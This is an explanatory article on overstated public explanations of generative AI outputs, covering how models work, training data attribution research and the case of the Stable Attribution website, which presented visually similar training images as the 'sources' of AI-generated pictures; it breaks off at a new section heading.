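# Overstated explanations of generative AI in product communication

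## What it means to explain a model's output

An overstated explanation is a public claim to know more about why a generative AI model produced an output than the evidence supports. Generative AI models are the programs behind chatbots and image and music generators. The companies that sell or promote them often give reasons for their outputs, such as the pictures an image drew on, the web pages behind an answer, the share of a song due to a particular artist, or the "thinking" that led to a reply. Some of these explanations are based on a measurement of the cause, while others are based on a measurement of something else or on no measurement at all. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

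### How models produce text and images

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that the model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Software around the model then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. After "The height of the Eiffel Tower in metres is", a good model puts most of the probability on "330".

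Training sets these probabilities. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is zero if *p* is 1 and grows as *p* gets smaller. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that reduces the penalty, and goes on to adjust the same parameters using the next stretch of text. Lin writes that the result is an approximation of how language continues in a given context, "not a table of canned completions".

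Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, has a neural network estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this for a great many pictures, with noise ranging from slight to so heavy that nothing of the picture remains. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and a user's prompt, and never opens a training image. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times, until a picture is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture.

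Every training item adjusts the same shared set of numbers, the model's parameters, and the finished parameters hold no record of how much each item changed each number. Models do memorise some items, meaning they can reproduce them exactly or nearly so, but even then they generate the copy from the parameters rather than retrieve a stored record. A search engine can log the record it returned, but a model that works from its parameters alone has no such log, so anyone who wants to know where an output came from has to find a way to measure it.

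Explaining a chatbot's output is more complicated because a chatbot includes more than its model. Lin distinguishes between what training has left in the parameters, the text the model reads during a conversation, and outside stores such as document collections and user profiles. In retrieval, the system fetches documents from a store while answering a question and adds them to the text the model reads.

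### Four claims about an output

Product language tends to run together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. This item resembles the output. The evidence is a similarity score, along with the name of the measure and of the collection it covers.
2. The system fetched this document and the model read it. The evidence is a record of the text in the model's input.
3. This item influenced the output. The evidence is a comparison with what the model would have produced had the item been absent from its training data.
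4. This is the computation that produced the output. The evidence is an intervention: change the supposed step inside the model, and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Suppose a chatbot answers, correctly, that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall.

To find text that resembles the answer, a program turns the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, image or sound so that similar items get similar numbers. It then looks for the web pages with the closest embeddings, a procedure known as similarity search. It will find many pages about the height of the tower. The top result might well be a page that somebody wrote yesterday, months after the model's training ended, and that had no part in the answer. The search doesn't involve the model that wrote the answer, yet the website Stable Attribution presented the results of such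 a search as the source images of AI-generated pictures.

The second claim is the easiest to settle. Many chatbots search the web, and the session log shows whether a page about the tower was in the model's input. But the answer may not have depended on that page, since the model may well have produced "330" from its parameters anyway. To test this, an engineer could change the figure on the fetched page to 350 and ask again. If the answer is still 330, it probably did not depend on the page.

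### Influence: what difference a training item made

The direct way to measure the influence of an item, or group of items, is a leave-one-out test, which means training a second model on everything else and comparing the two models' outputs. This is impractical for pretraining, the main phase of training a large model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, point out that pretraining is expensive to run even once. Also, so many pages give the Eiffel Tower's height that removing any one of them would probably change nothing, while removing them all might make the model's answer unreliable. It may be impossible to say anything more specific than that each page contributed a little.

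Researchers therefore use training data attribution methods, which estimate influence without retraining. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, took about 5,400 facts, and compared ways of finding the passages behind each. BM25, an old search formula, scores the words a passage shares with the query. Their own method, TrackStar, compares the direction in which training on a passage would push the parameters with the direction in which training on the fact itself would push them. BM25's top ten included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar's. The team then trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's.

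This check favours TrackStar somewhat, because the effect of one more training step is close to what TrackStar's formula estimates, and adding a passage at the end of training is not the same as leaving it out from the start. But the same pattern appeared in a smaller trial on Wikipedia sentences, where even sentences the dataset lists as stating the fact had less effect (0.52%) than TrackStar's choices (0.90%). Some influential passages look odd to a human reader. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages strengthen a model's general expectations about names and places, which it uses when it has to guess. The mismatch shrank as models grew and trained for longer. It was still present in the largest model they tested, but it may be smaller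 in today's far larger systems.

Researchers can know in advance which examples taught a model a fact if they make up the fact and train the model on it. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used this method, training a model on made-up facts until it had memorised them. Nobody has that kind of control over a fact as common as the height of the Eiffel Tower.

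### Computation: what happened inside the model

The fourth claim belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's computation from its internal numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses a well-known case to show what counts as evidence for such a claim. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal activity suggested that it first reached "Texas" and then "Austin". To test this hypothesis, the researchers suppressed the internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas and put one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". This result counts as evidence because a wrong explanation could have failed the test. Šekrst and Geld note that some doubt remains, because the features belong to a substitute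 network that imitates the original model in a more readable form.

Researchers have done this kind of work on the Eiffel Tower's location. The starting point is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran the model three times: once normally; once with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which tended to make the model lose the answer "Seattle"; and once with the same noise but one internal state restored to its value from the normal run. If restoring that state brings "Seattle" back, the state matters for recalling the fact. Across 1,000 factual statements in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the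 last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Meng and colleagues then edited the parameters at the locations they had found. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome also changed related outputs, including advice to fly to Rome to see it. But the new "knowledge" was fragile, and the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not bring up the Eiffel Tower. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) also moved the tower from Paris to Rome, in a small Google model called Gemma-2-2B, and compared the internal features before and after. The features that changed included some for the two cities' names and some for their history and geography. However, they read the features through a substitute network, which matched the model much less well on the edited fact.

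All of this concerns the Eiffel Tower's location. Meng and colleagues state that they did not investigate numerical knowledge, so a company would need new experiments to tell users how its chatbot arrives at the tower's height of 330 metres.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and assumes the model based its prediction on that reason. A convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no cause to doubt it.

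Neither user satisfaction nor an improvement in users' decisions is evidence that an explanation is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each prediction, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, because they could use them to tell which predictions were right. The highlights still would not show how the model reached those predictions. Asking people to grade explanations for faithfulness does not help either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

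Researchers can test an explanation indirectly by checking its consequences. If it identifies certain words in the input as decisive, they can delete those words and see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because every explanation leaves something out. They call for judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input.

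Language models make the problem worse because they are best at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the possibility that training on human preferences works against faithful explanations. As Sarkar (2024) stresses in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, when a user asks a chatbot why it said 330 metres, the reply comes from another run of text generation. The reasoning traces that some products display before an answer also need testing.

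### What makes an explanation overstated

Faithfulness depends on how well an explanation matches the model, whereas overstatement depends on whether the explanation claims more than the evidence supports. An explanation can therefore be both faithful and overstated. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot took the figure of 330 metres from a certain encyclopaedia article, but its only evidence is a similarity search. The explanation is overstated even if that article happened to matter most. A simplified explanation need not be overstated. A similarity search can support the statement "These are the most similar images in our collection", even though it leaves out nearly everything about how a picture came about, but the same search can't support "These are the images it came from".

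Since the definition concerns public accounts, the same research can be described carefully in one account and overstated in another. Šekrst and Geld discuss an Anthropic tool that puts a model's internal states into English. They describe the technical paper as careful and the public announcement, which used the phrase "turning Claude's thoughts into text", as less careful, though the announcement did include a caveat that the texts can be wrong.

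Exaggerating what a product can do is different from overstating how it works, because customers can test the first kind of claim by using the product. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes an IBM executive's boast that the company's Watson system could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A hospital can test that by giving Watson texts and checking the results. The paper also quotes the lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, who said that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of one game. Playing against AlphaGo would not show whether "thought" is the right word for what happened inside it. A product can work flawlessly even if the explanation of how it works is wrong, and customers cannot discover the error by using it. For example, a chatbot can correctly give the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres even if its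 maker is wrong about how it produced the figure.

Mitchell's examples illustrate a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (SIGART Newsletter, April 1976). McDermott objected to "wishful mnemonics", which Paine (2009) explains in a blog post as names for what a programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does. A researcher who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is, in the words Mitchell quotes, "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised labelling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. He was writing about names researchers gave to their own code. Product pages use labels such as "sources", "influences" and "thinking" for customers who never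 see the code, but his exercise still works. A writer can replace "sources" with "the ten images with the nearest embeddings" and see how much of the explanation is left.

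## How Stable Attribution presented similar images as sources

Stable Attribution was a free website for tracing AI-generated pictures to the human-made pictures behind them. Chroma, which makes a database for storing and searching embeddings, launched it in February 2023. A visitor uploaded a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the site returned images from the generator's training data as the picture's sources. As far as outsiders can tell, these were just the training images that looked most like the upload.

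At the time, artists were complaining that developers of image generators had used their work without permission, and Getty Images was suing Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion was easier to investigate than rivals such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 because its training data came from LAION, a public list of web addresses and captions. *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* describes a search tool that Willison built for a small part of that data during an investigation with Andy Baio. Artists could use such a tool to look for their pictures in the part it covered, but not to learn whether those pictures had affected a particular output.

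### What Chroma promised

In *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 6*, posted on 10 February 2023, Chroma wrote that Stable Attribution let anyone "find the humans behind AI generated images". It made a claim about influence, saying that the tool could identify the training images "which most contributed to the generated image".

Chroma's co-founder, Anton Troynikov, told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted to know if there was a technical way to keep technologists and artists from having to compete, according to Science Times' *How Stable Attribution Creates AI-Generated Art, Determines Artist?* (2023). If a tool could attribute each picture, a company could pay the people whose work it trained on in proportion to their contribution. Users who liked a picture could also trace it back to the work that contributed to it, which would make the generator a kind of search engine.

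Both ideas depend on the identified images having actually contributed to the output. If the tool measures resemblance, the payments go to artists whose work looks like the output, even if training on that work had little or no effect on it.

Finding "the humans" who made the images was a separate difficulty. Troynikov said that Chroma had the images' web addresses, but these often led to a content delivery network, a service that stores files for many websites. Such an address shows where a file was stored but doesn't identify its creator. Chroma therefore put a form on the site where visitors could submit a creator's name, and Troynikov hoped that the owners of the networks and websites would help connect images to their creators.

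### How the search worked

In its product copy, Chroma says version 1 of the algorithm "decodes" a generated image into the most similar examples from the training data. This is a three-step similarity search.

First, a neural network turns the uploaded picture into an embedding. *EKILA* (Balan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for paying the artists whose work goes into AI images, lists Stable Attribution among the tools that use CLIP for this. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. In Science Times's retelling of his interview, however, Troynikov talked about the numerical representations that Stable Diffusion itself uses, so there is some doubt about which network Chroma chose. The rest of the procedure is the same either way.

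Second, the software compares this embedding with precomputed embeddings of the training images. Even a small company could do this. LAION had released CLIP embeddings for its collection of two billion images, along with an index for finding the nearest ones quickly, according to *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023). Third, the software returns the images with the highest similarity scores.

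The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, each with *n* numbers, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *aₙbₙ*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

where ‖*a*‖, the length of *a*, is the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *aₙ*². The score is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposites.

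Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a generated picture has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and training image A has (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both embeddings have length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. The table adds two more training images and a second upload, a camera photograph with the embedding (−1, 2, 2).

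| Training image | Embedding | Similarity to the generated picture | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| B | (1, −2, 2) | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| C | (−2, 2, 1) | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The search returns A as the top "source" of the generated picture and C as the top "source" of the photograph. But no model made the photograph, so no training image can have influenced it. The closest match to a holiday snapshot from 1995 may be a picture a stranger took on the same beach twenty years later. A minimum score would not solve the problem, because the photograph's best match scores as high as the generated picture's.

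Stable Diffusion plays no part in the calculation. The search uses the upload, the collection and the network that makes the embeddings, so it would give the same results if Stable Diffusion had never existed. It would also return LAION images for a picture from DALL-E 2, whose training data OpenAI had not published. *I accidentally built a meme search engine* (Reed, 2024) describes using CLIP and a similar network, SigLIP, to search a collection of memes. The app that inspired Reed did the same for images from Tumblr. Its users could click on an image to see similar ones, but they would have no reason to think the image was made from them.

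### From resemblance to influence

In its product copy, Chroma argued for treating visually similar images as sources. A member of Open Education Global's forum quoted the argument at length in a post called *Stable Attribution*. Chroma explained that the model is trained to recreate images from their captions as closely as possible. From millions of images, it learns general concepts, such as what humans look like, and more distinctive details, such as textures, poses and compositions. Chroma acknowledged that a generated image is usually new, but inferred from the training method that "the most influential images are the most visually similar ones", especially in their details.

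According to Science Times, Troynikov said that training aims to reproduce the original images as closely as possible, so a generated image will have a numerical representation close to those of the images that most influenced it.

Training rewards a model for reconstructing its training images, which is a good reason to expect its outputs to look like the training data in general. At most, this shows that the images that influence an output tend to resemble it. The tool relied on the reverse inference, that an image resembling the output had influenced it. Children tend to look like their parents, but in a database of two billion faces, the closest match to a child could easily be an unrelated child.

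Chroma's sentence is true only if ranking the training images by similarity gives roughly the same order as ranking them by influence, at least near the top. That is doubtful when the data contains many pictures of the same thing. A generated picture of the Golden Gate Bridge will closely resemble some photographs of it, but removing any one of them from the training data would probably change the generated picture very little, as with the many web pages that give the Eiffel Tower's height. Chroma itself listed "redundancy" in the training data among the reasons version 1 was imperfect.

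For similar images to be the sources, images that look nothing like the output would also have to matter less than those that resemble it. But according to the copy, the model learns general concepts from millions of images. Chang and colleagues also found a gap between resemblance and influence in text, which is another reason for caution.

The embeddings would also have to capture the right kind of similarity. The copy's best point is that if a generated picture contains an unusual pattern found in only a few training images, those images are likely sources. But CLIP is a poor choice for finding them. Balan and colleagues describe the CLIP-based approach as measuring the semantic similarity of whole images, which roughly means whether they show the same sort of thing. To pick up local details, their own system cuts each image into tiles and compares 21 pieces, including the whole image.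 If Stable Attribution did use CLIP on whole images, its search was weakest on the details that Chroma's argument relied on.

Even a correct ranking would not have justified the word "sources", because the fifteen most influential images out of 2.3 billion might together account for only a tiny part of the result.

The direct way to check the sentence would be to retrain Stable Diffusion without the fifteen "sources", generate the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise, and see whether it changes more than it does when fifteen other images are left out. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, call this kind of test computationally infeasible for image generators. They consider it intuitive that a close match is more likely to have had an influence, and in their own test off-the-shelf embeddings did much better than chance.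 Still, they write that assessing visual similarity "is not equivalent to attributing data influence". Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* reports that Dai and Gifford of MIT found in 2026 that in larger training sets the closest match is almost never the cause.

The exception is a training image that the model reproduces almost exactly. Wang and colleagues put such an image's influence at nearly 100%, and a similarity search is a sensible way to find it. Balan and colleagues' search found several near-identical product photographs that the generator seemed to have memorised.

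### The same assumption in research

Chroma's inference was common among specialists. As late as 2024, *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* described attribution of generated images as "typically done with image similarity search". Balan and colleagues went further than Chroma by designing a system that would divide royalties according to similarity scores. But they acknowledged that, like Stable Attribution, they assumed that correlation "is a good approximation to causation", because retraining a model to check was impractical at that scale.

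The admission comes in the conclusion of their paper, whereas the abstract refers to the "training data responsible for an AI-generated image". On LAION data, the paper reports that 83% of the system's top matches were correct, compared with 56% for CLIP. However, the researchers determined correctness by asking online workers whether pairs of images were visually similar. The figures therefore measure how well the system finds images that people consider similar, and they would be just as high if none of those images had influenced the output.

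*ProMark* (2024) drops Stable Attribution's assumption. It proposes putting invisible watermarks in the training images and looking for them in the outputs, and it states that it makes "no assumption that visual similarity approximates causation". Chroma could also have kept its software and described the similar images more carefully. For example, the website *reversediffusion.xyz* places a generated image on a map among 625,000 training images, and a description of the project calls the nearby ones images "whose features may have influenced the output".

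### How the press reported it

Journalists mostly repeated Chroma's claim. PC Gamer's *Put a name to the artwork behind AI art* introduced the tool as a way to "sniff out the source images" that had probably gone into a piece of AI art. The reporter tried it on a picture he had made by asking Stable Diffusion for a giant PC that wanders the woods in search of PC parts to eat. The results, which he presented as images the generator had "likely referenced", included a product banner, a lifestyle shot of a product and an image from a vocational school in Spain. A generator has no access to its training images while it works, and the reporter might have taken an odd match such as the school picture as a reason to ask what the search was measuring.

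The article did mention that similarity is not a perfect guide to what went into an image. It also quoted Chroma's statement that version 1 "isn't perfect", partly because the training process is noisy, and its view that attribution "is not an impossible problem". But these caveats suggest that the tool does the right thing with some errors, and they don't tell readers that it measured something else.

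FlowingData, a blog about statistics and visualisation, correctly described the tool as one that looks for the most similar images in the training data. But it wrongly described the generator as taking "bits and pieces from existing people-made images" and trying to mash them together. Diffusion models build a picture from noise, so there is no definite list of source images to recover. If they did combine pieces of existing images, such a list would exist, and looking for the pieces would be a reasonable way to recover it. The mash-up theory therefore makes Chroma's claim sound obvious, and the claim seems to confirm the theory because the site displays what look like the pieces.

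Analytics India Magazine's *Find the Real AI Artists with This Powerful New Tool* said that uploading a picture of stormtroopers eating ice cream in Central Park would bring up "the source images used for creating it". Further down, it explained that the algorithm matches the picture with the most similar images in its dataset. The summary at the top, which the magazine labels as drafted with AI, kept the claim about sources but left out the explanation. By April, Science Times had confused the tool with the image generator, writing that Stable Attribution "generates AI art".

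### Criticism and closure

Doubts appeared within days. The forum member who quoted the product copy saw elements of some "source" images in the picture he examined, but wrote that he could not say how Stable Diffusion had used them and added, "It's not just mixing pixels." He also reported speculation that the tool was finding similar images in the training data rather than the sources, and linked to a tweet by the artist Mat Dryhurst. Bjarnason's *AI is a hail mary pass* called the tool an interesting experiment and noted that commenters on the technology forum Hacker News had pointed out quite a few limitations.

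On 6 February the AI expert Alex Champandard defended Stable Attribution against people who called it flawed. He argued that every generative tool should include something like it, so that users could find out whether an output infringed on the training data. This is a reasonable use for a similarity search, because a user who wants to avoid publishing a near-copy of somebody's work needs to know what the picture resembles but doesn't need to know what caused it.

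Troynikov responded to the criticism on Twitter, and PC Gamer added an update to the top of its article. According to the update, Troynikov had explained in more detail how the tool worked, repeated that it did not work as intended on images that were not AI-generated, and acknowledged "a lot of room for improvement". Some parts of the tool were not yet running in the public version. PC Gamer now called the tool "rocky" and warned that it was hard to tell how much any one image out of billions contributes to another.

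The software scores photographs and AI images in the same way, so if its results for a photograph mean only "these look similar", a user has no reason to read more into its results for a generated picture. Restricting the tool to AI images makes some sense, because the training images that influenced a Stable Diffusion picture are at least somewhere in the collection, while a photograph has none. But to call the results "sources" for generated pictures alone, Chroma would have needed separate evidence that similarity indicates influence. Neither the product copy nor PC Gamer's summary of the clarification mentions any.

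Chroma kept discussing the project publicly for a while. Chroma's *The Embedding Revolution* (2023), a post of 2 March, announced a long podcast interview with Troynikov, with a segment of under four minutes titled "Stable Attribution and systematic bias". The site later closed. The forum thread preserves its farewell message, signed "the authors": "This was fun, but we've had our time in the sun." The message gave no reason for the closure and did not correct the results that visitors had already downloaded and shared. The tool's description remained online in at least one place after the site closed. Future Tools' *Stable Attribution* (2023), an entry in a directory of AI products, says that the tool "will identify the human-made source images and the people who made them".

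## Whether the most similar training image caused the output

A leave-one-out test can show whether a training image influenced a picture, if the models trained with and without that image get the same prompt and starting noise. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) notes that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to make similar pictures from the same noise. A large difference between the two pictures in the test is therefore evidence that the missing image mattered.

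If *f*(*S*) is a score for how well a model trained on the set *S* can reproduce the output, then

influence of image *i* = *f*(*S*) − *f*(*S* without *i*)

Testing every image in a set of *N* takes *N* + 1 training runs, so researchers have spent years looking for cheaper estimates.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, need only one trained model. They estimate how much the model's error on an output *y* would rise if training image *zᵢ* had been absent:

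rise in *L*(*y*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*zᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of training images and *L* is the model's error in reconstructing an image. The gradient ∇*L* is how fast that error changes as each parameter changes, and the Hessian *H* measures how fast the gradient of the average training error changes. (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*zᵢ*) estimates how far the parameters would have shifted without training image *zᵢ*. Multiplying this by ∇*L*(*y*) estimates the resulting change in error on the output *y*.

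A simple example is a "model" whose one parameter is the average of its training values, 2, 4 and 9, and whose error on each value is half the squared difference between the value and the parameter. The parameter is 5. Removing the 9 would lower it to 3, a shift of −2, but the formula estimates the shift as (5 − 9)/3, or about −1.33. With a thousand values, the estimate would be off by only 0.1 per cent. The calculation is much harder for image generators, because they have at least millions of parameters and the Hessian has a row and a column for each. Researchers have to approximate the Hessian too, and Georgiev and colleagues warn that such estimates can be inaccurate for modern networks.

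Their own method compares gradients at individual steps as a model turns noise into a picture. In one example, a small model made a picture of a horse in 1,000 steps, numbered downwards. The researchers took the unfinished picture at various steps, completed it many times and counted how often the result was a horse. The share of horses rose steeply between about step 650 and step 500, so those were the steps at which to look for the training images behind the horse. Some training images pushed a picture towards its final form at early steps and away from it later.

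Another approach is to create cases in which part of the answer is known. In a 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues briefly trained a finished generator on an extra picture, or on a few pictures in one style. They then had it draw the new object or style, so the extra pictures certainly had some influence on the results. They made more than 18,000 models this way and could check how highly a similarity search ranked the added pictures. But a picture that gets its own round of training at the end probably has much more effect than one among billions.

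In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) reversed the leave-one-out test. They made the model unlearn the output and checked the training images, rather than making it unlearn a training image and checking the output. They adjusted the parameters to raise the model's error on the generated picture, with a penalty for changes that would damage what else it had learned. Each training image's score was the resulting rise in the model's error on that image. One round of unlearning scores the whole training set. Sony has a version of the idea for music.

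The team then checked the scores by retraining. They used 118,287 captioned photographs, a set small enough to train on repeatedly, and 110 generated pictures. For each picture and each method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images that the method ranked highest, trained a new model from scratch and measured how much the error on the picture rose. The table gives some of the results, in thousandths. DINO makes image embeddings, as CLIP does, and TRAK is the gradient method that Georgiev and colleagues built theirs on.

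| Images removed before retraining | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Most similar according to CLIP | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Most similar according to DINO | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Highest scores from TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Highest scores from unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Resemblance is clearly somewhat useful here, since removing similar images did more damage than removing random ones. With 4,000 images removed, DINO even beat TRAK. Unlearning did better still. Removing 4,000 random photographs did no more damage than removing 500, presumably because the remaining photographs could substitute for the ones removed.

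However, this experiment tests groups of at least 500 images, so it doesn't show that the top-ranked image, or any other single image, made a difference. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) has the same limitation, because it tested its method by removing the 1,000 highest-ranked images for each output. A product that displays one "source" picture, or fifteen, would need evidence about the effect of that few images.

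These methods also take a lot of time or storage. According to *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), one existing method takes hours to run, and another stores 30 GB of gradients for 19 GB of training images. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues wrote in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (May 2026) that attribution methods still lacked the reliability and robustness needed for real-world use.

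### A model that can lose a training image

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (August 2026), MIT researchers Dai and Gifford published a way to run leave-one-out tests on a large scale without estimating the results. They built each generator as an ensemble of diffusion models trained separately on different but overlapping portions of the training data. At every step from noise to picture, all the models estimate the noise and the ensemble uses the average. To find out what a generator would have produced without a certain image, the researchers switch off every model that trained on that image and run the others from the same starting noise.

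Switching off the components trained on one image must not remove any other image. Suppose there are four components and each image is used to train a different pair, which allows six images. If image A was used to train components 1 and 2, removing it leaves components 3 and 4. Every other image was assigned to a different pair, so at least one of the remaining components was trained on it. With 22 components and 11 for each image, the same rule allows 705,432 images. Most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had 22 components. Ordinary leave-one-out testing would need a new model for every image.

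Removing one image this way switches off about half the ensemble, which also changes the relative weight of the other images. If the generated picture still comes out nearly the same after this slightly larger change, the evidence against the removed image's influence is stronger.

Dai and Gifford call the largest change that any single removal causes the counterfactual radius. For a generated picture *y*,

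CR(*y*) = max*ᵢ* *d*(*y*, *yᵢ*)

where *yᵢ* is the picture the ensemble makes without unit *i* and *d* is a measure of the distance between two pictures. A unit can be one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. If a training set had four units and removing them one at a time changed the picture by 3, 12, 5 and 4, the radius would be 12. A small radius means that none of the units was necessary for anything like this picture to appear.

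They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, celebrity faces and paintings. They then calculated the radius for 25 to 100 pictures from each. The average radius fell as the training sets grew, approximately following a power law:

average radius ≈ *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ

where *N* is the number of training images and *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to the results. If *b* were one half, for instance, a hundred times as many images would shrink the radius to a tenth. On a logarithmic scale, training set size accounted for 85% of the variation in average radius when the researchers compared pictures pixel by pixel. It accounted for only 59% when they compared embeddings, so the trend in what the pictures show is a good deal looser than the trend in their pixels.

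The unusual design of the models could have produced the result, so Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits: one on a set of 256 images, one on a set of 1,024, and one for each way of leaving a single image out of either set. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the decline is real, although it covers only tiny greyscale pictures and a fourfold increase in data. The decline also appeared in ensembles that follow text prompts, in ensembles that saw every image the same number of times, and with two other measures of distance.

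For people and artists, the radius was also smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. The evidence about artists is more limited than the evidence about single images because it comes from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000 from a different collection. The kind of art, rather than the amount, may explain some of the difference between them.

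In a 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford tested whether a picture can be completely independent of every unit. Tiny random differences make a radius of exactly zero practically impossible with colour images, so they trained an ensemble on digits made up of pure black and white pixels. The units were 190 random batches, which works out at over 300 digits each. For 14 of the ensemble's 3,731 outputs, removing any one unit left every pixel unchanged.

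### How often the closest match is wrong

The same ensembles provide a direct test of similarity search. Dai and Gifford find the training image closest to a generated picture, remove that image's unit from the training data, and generate the picture again. If the removed image is still the closest match to the new picture, the match didn't depend on the model having seen the image, and they count the attribution as false.

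A model trained on 1,336 artworks made a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works in its training data, the model made a clearly different picture. Another model, trained on 50,000 artworks, made a picture whose closest match was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*. Without any of Jones's works in its training data, it made almost the same picture. A visitor to an attribution website would have found both matches equally convincing.

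To turn such cases into a rate, the researchers allow for the fact that a closest match can change by accident. They divide one proportion by another:

false attribution rate = *p*₁ / *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the proportion of outputs that keep their closest match after that match is removed from training, and *p*₂ is the proportion that keep it after a different, randomly chosen unit is removed. If 72 of 100 outputs keep their match in the first case and 90 in the second, the rate is 0.72/0.90, or 80%. The calculation assumes that accidental changes are about equally common whether or not the attribution was correct.

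The rate of false attributions was higher for ensembles trained on more data. It also rose almost continuously, though at different speeds, in two further series of ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing. The rate rose whether matches were based on embeddings or pixels. Kaptur's summary, that the closest match is almost never the cause in larger training sets, is somewhat stronger than the paper's description of false attributions as "prevalent".

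Even in small training sets, the images most similar to an output can differ from those that influenced it most. In their 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford trained ordinary models on 384 images, leaving out one at a time, and generated 1,024 pictures. For each picture, they listed the eight most similar training images and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for only 283 of the pictures, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

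A "false" attribution in this sense may still involve an image that affected the output. The image could have changed a few details, but the attribution counts as false if the new picture still resembles that image more than any other. The image could also have been one of several that had the same effect.

### Ten pictures of one lighthouse

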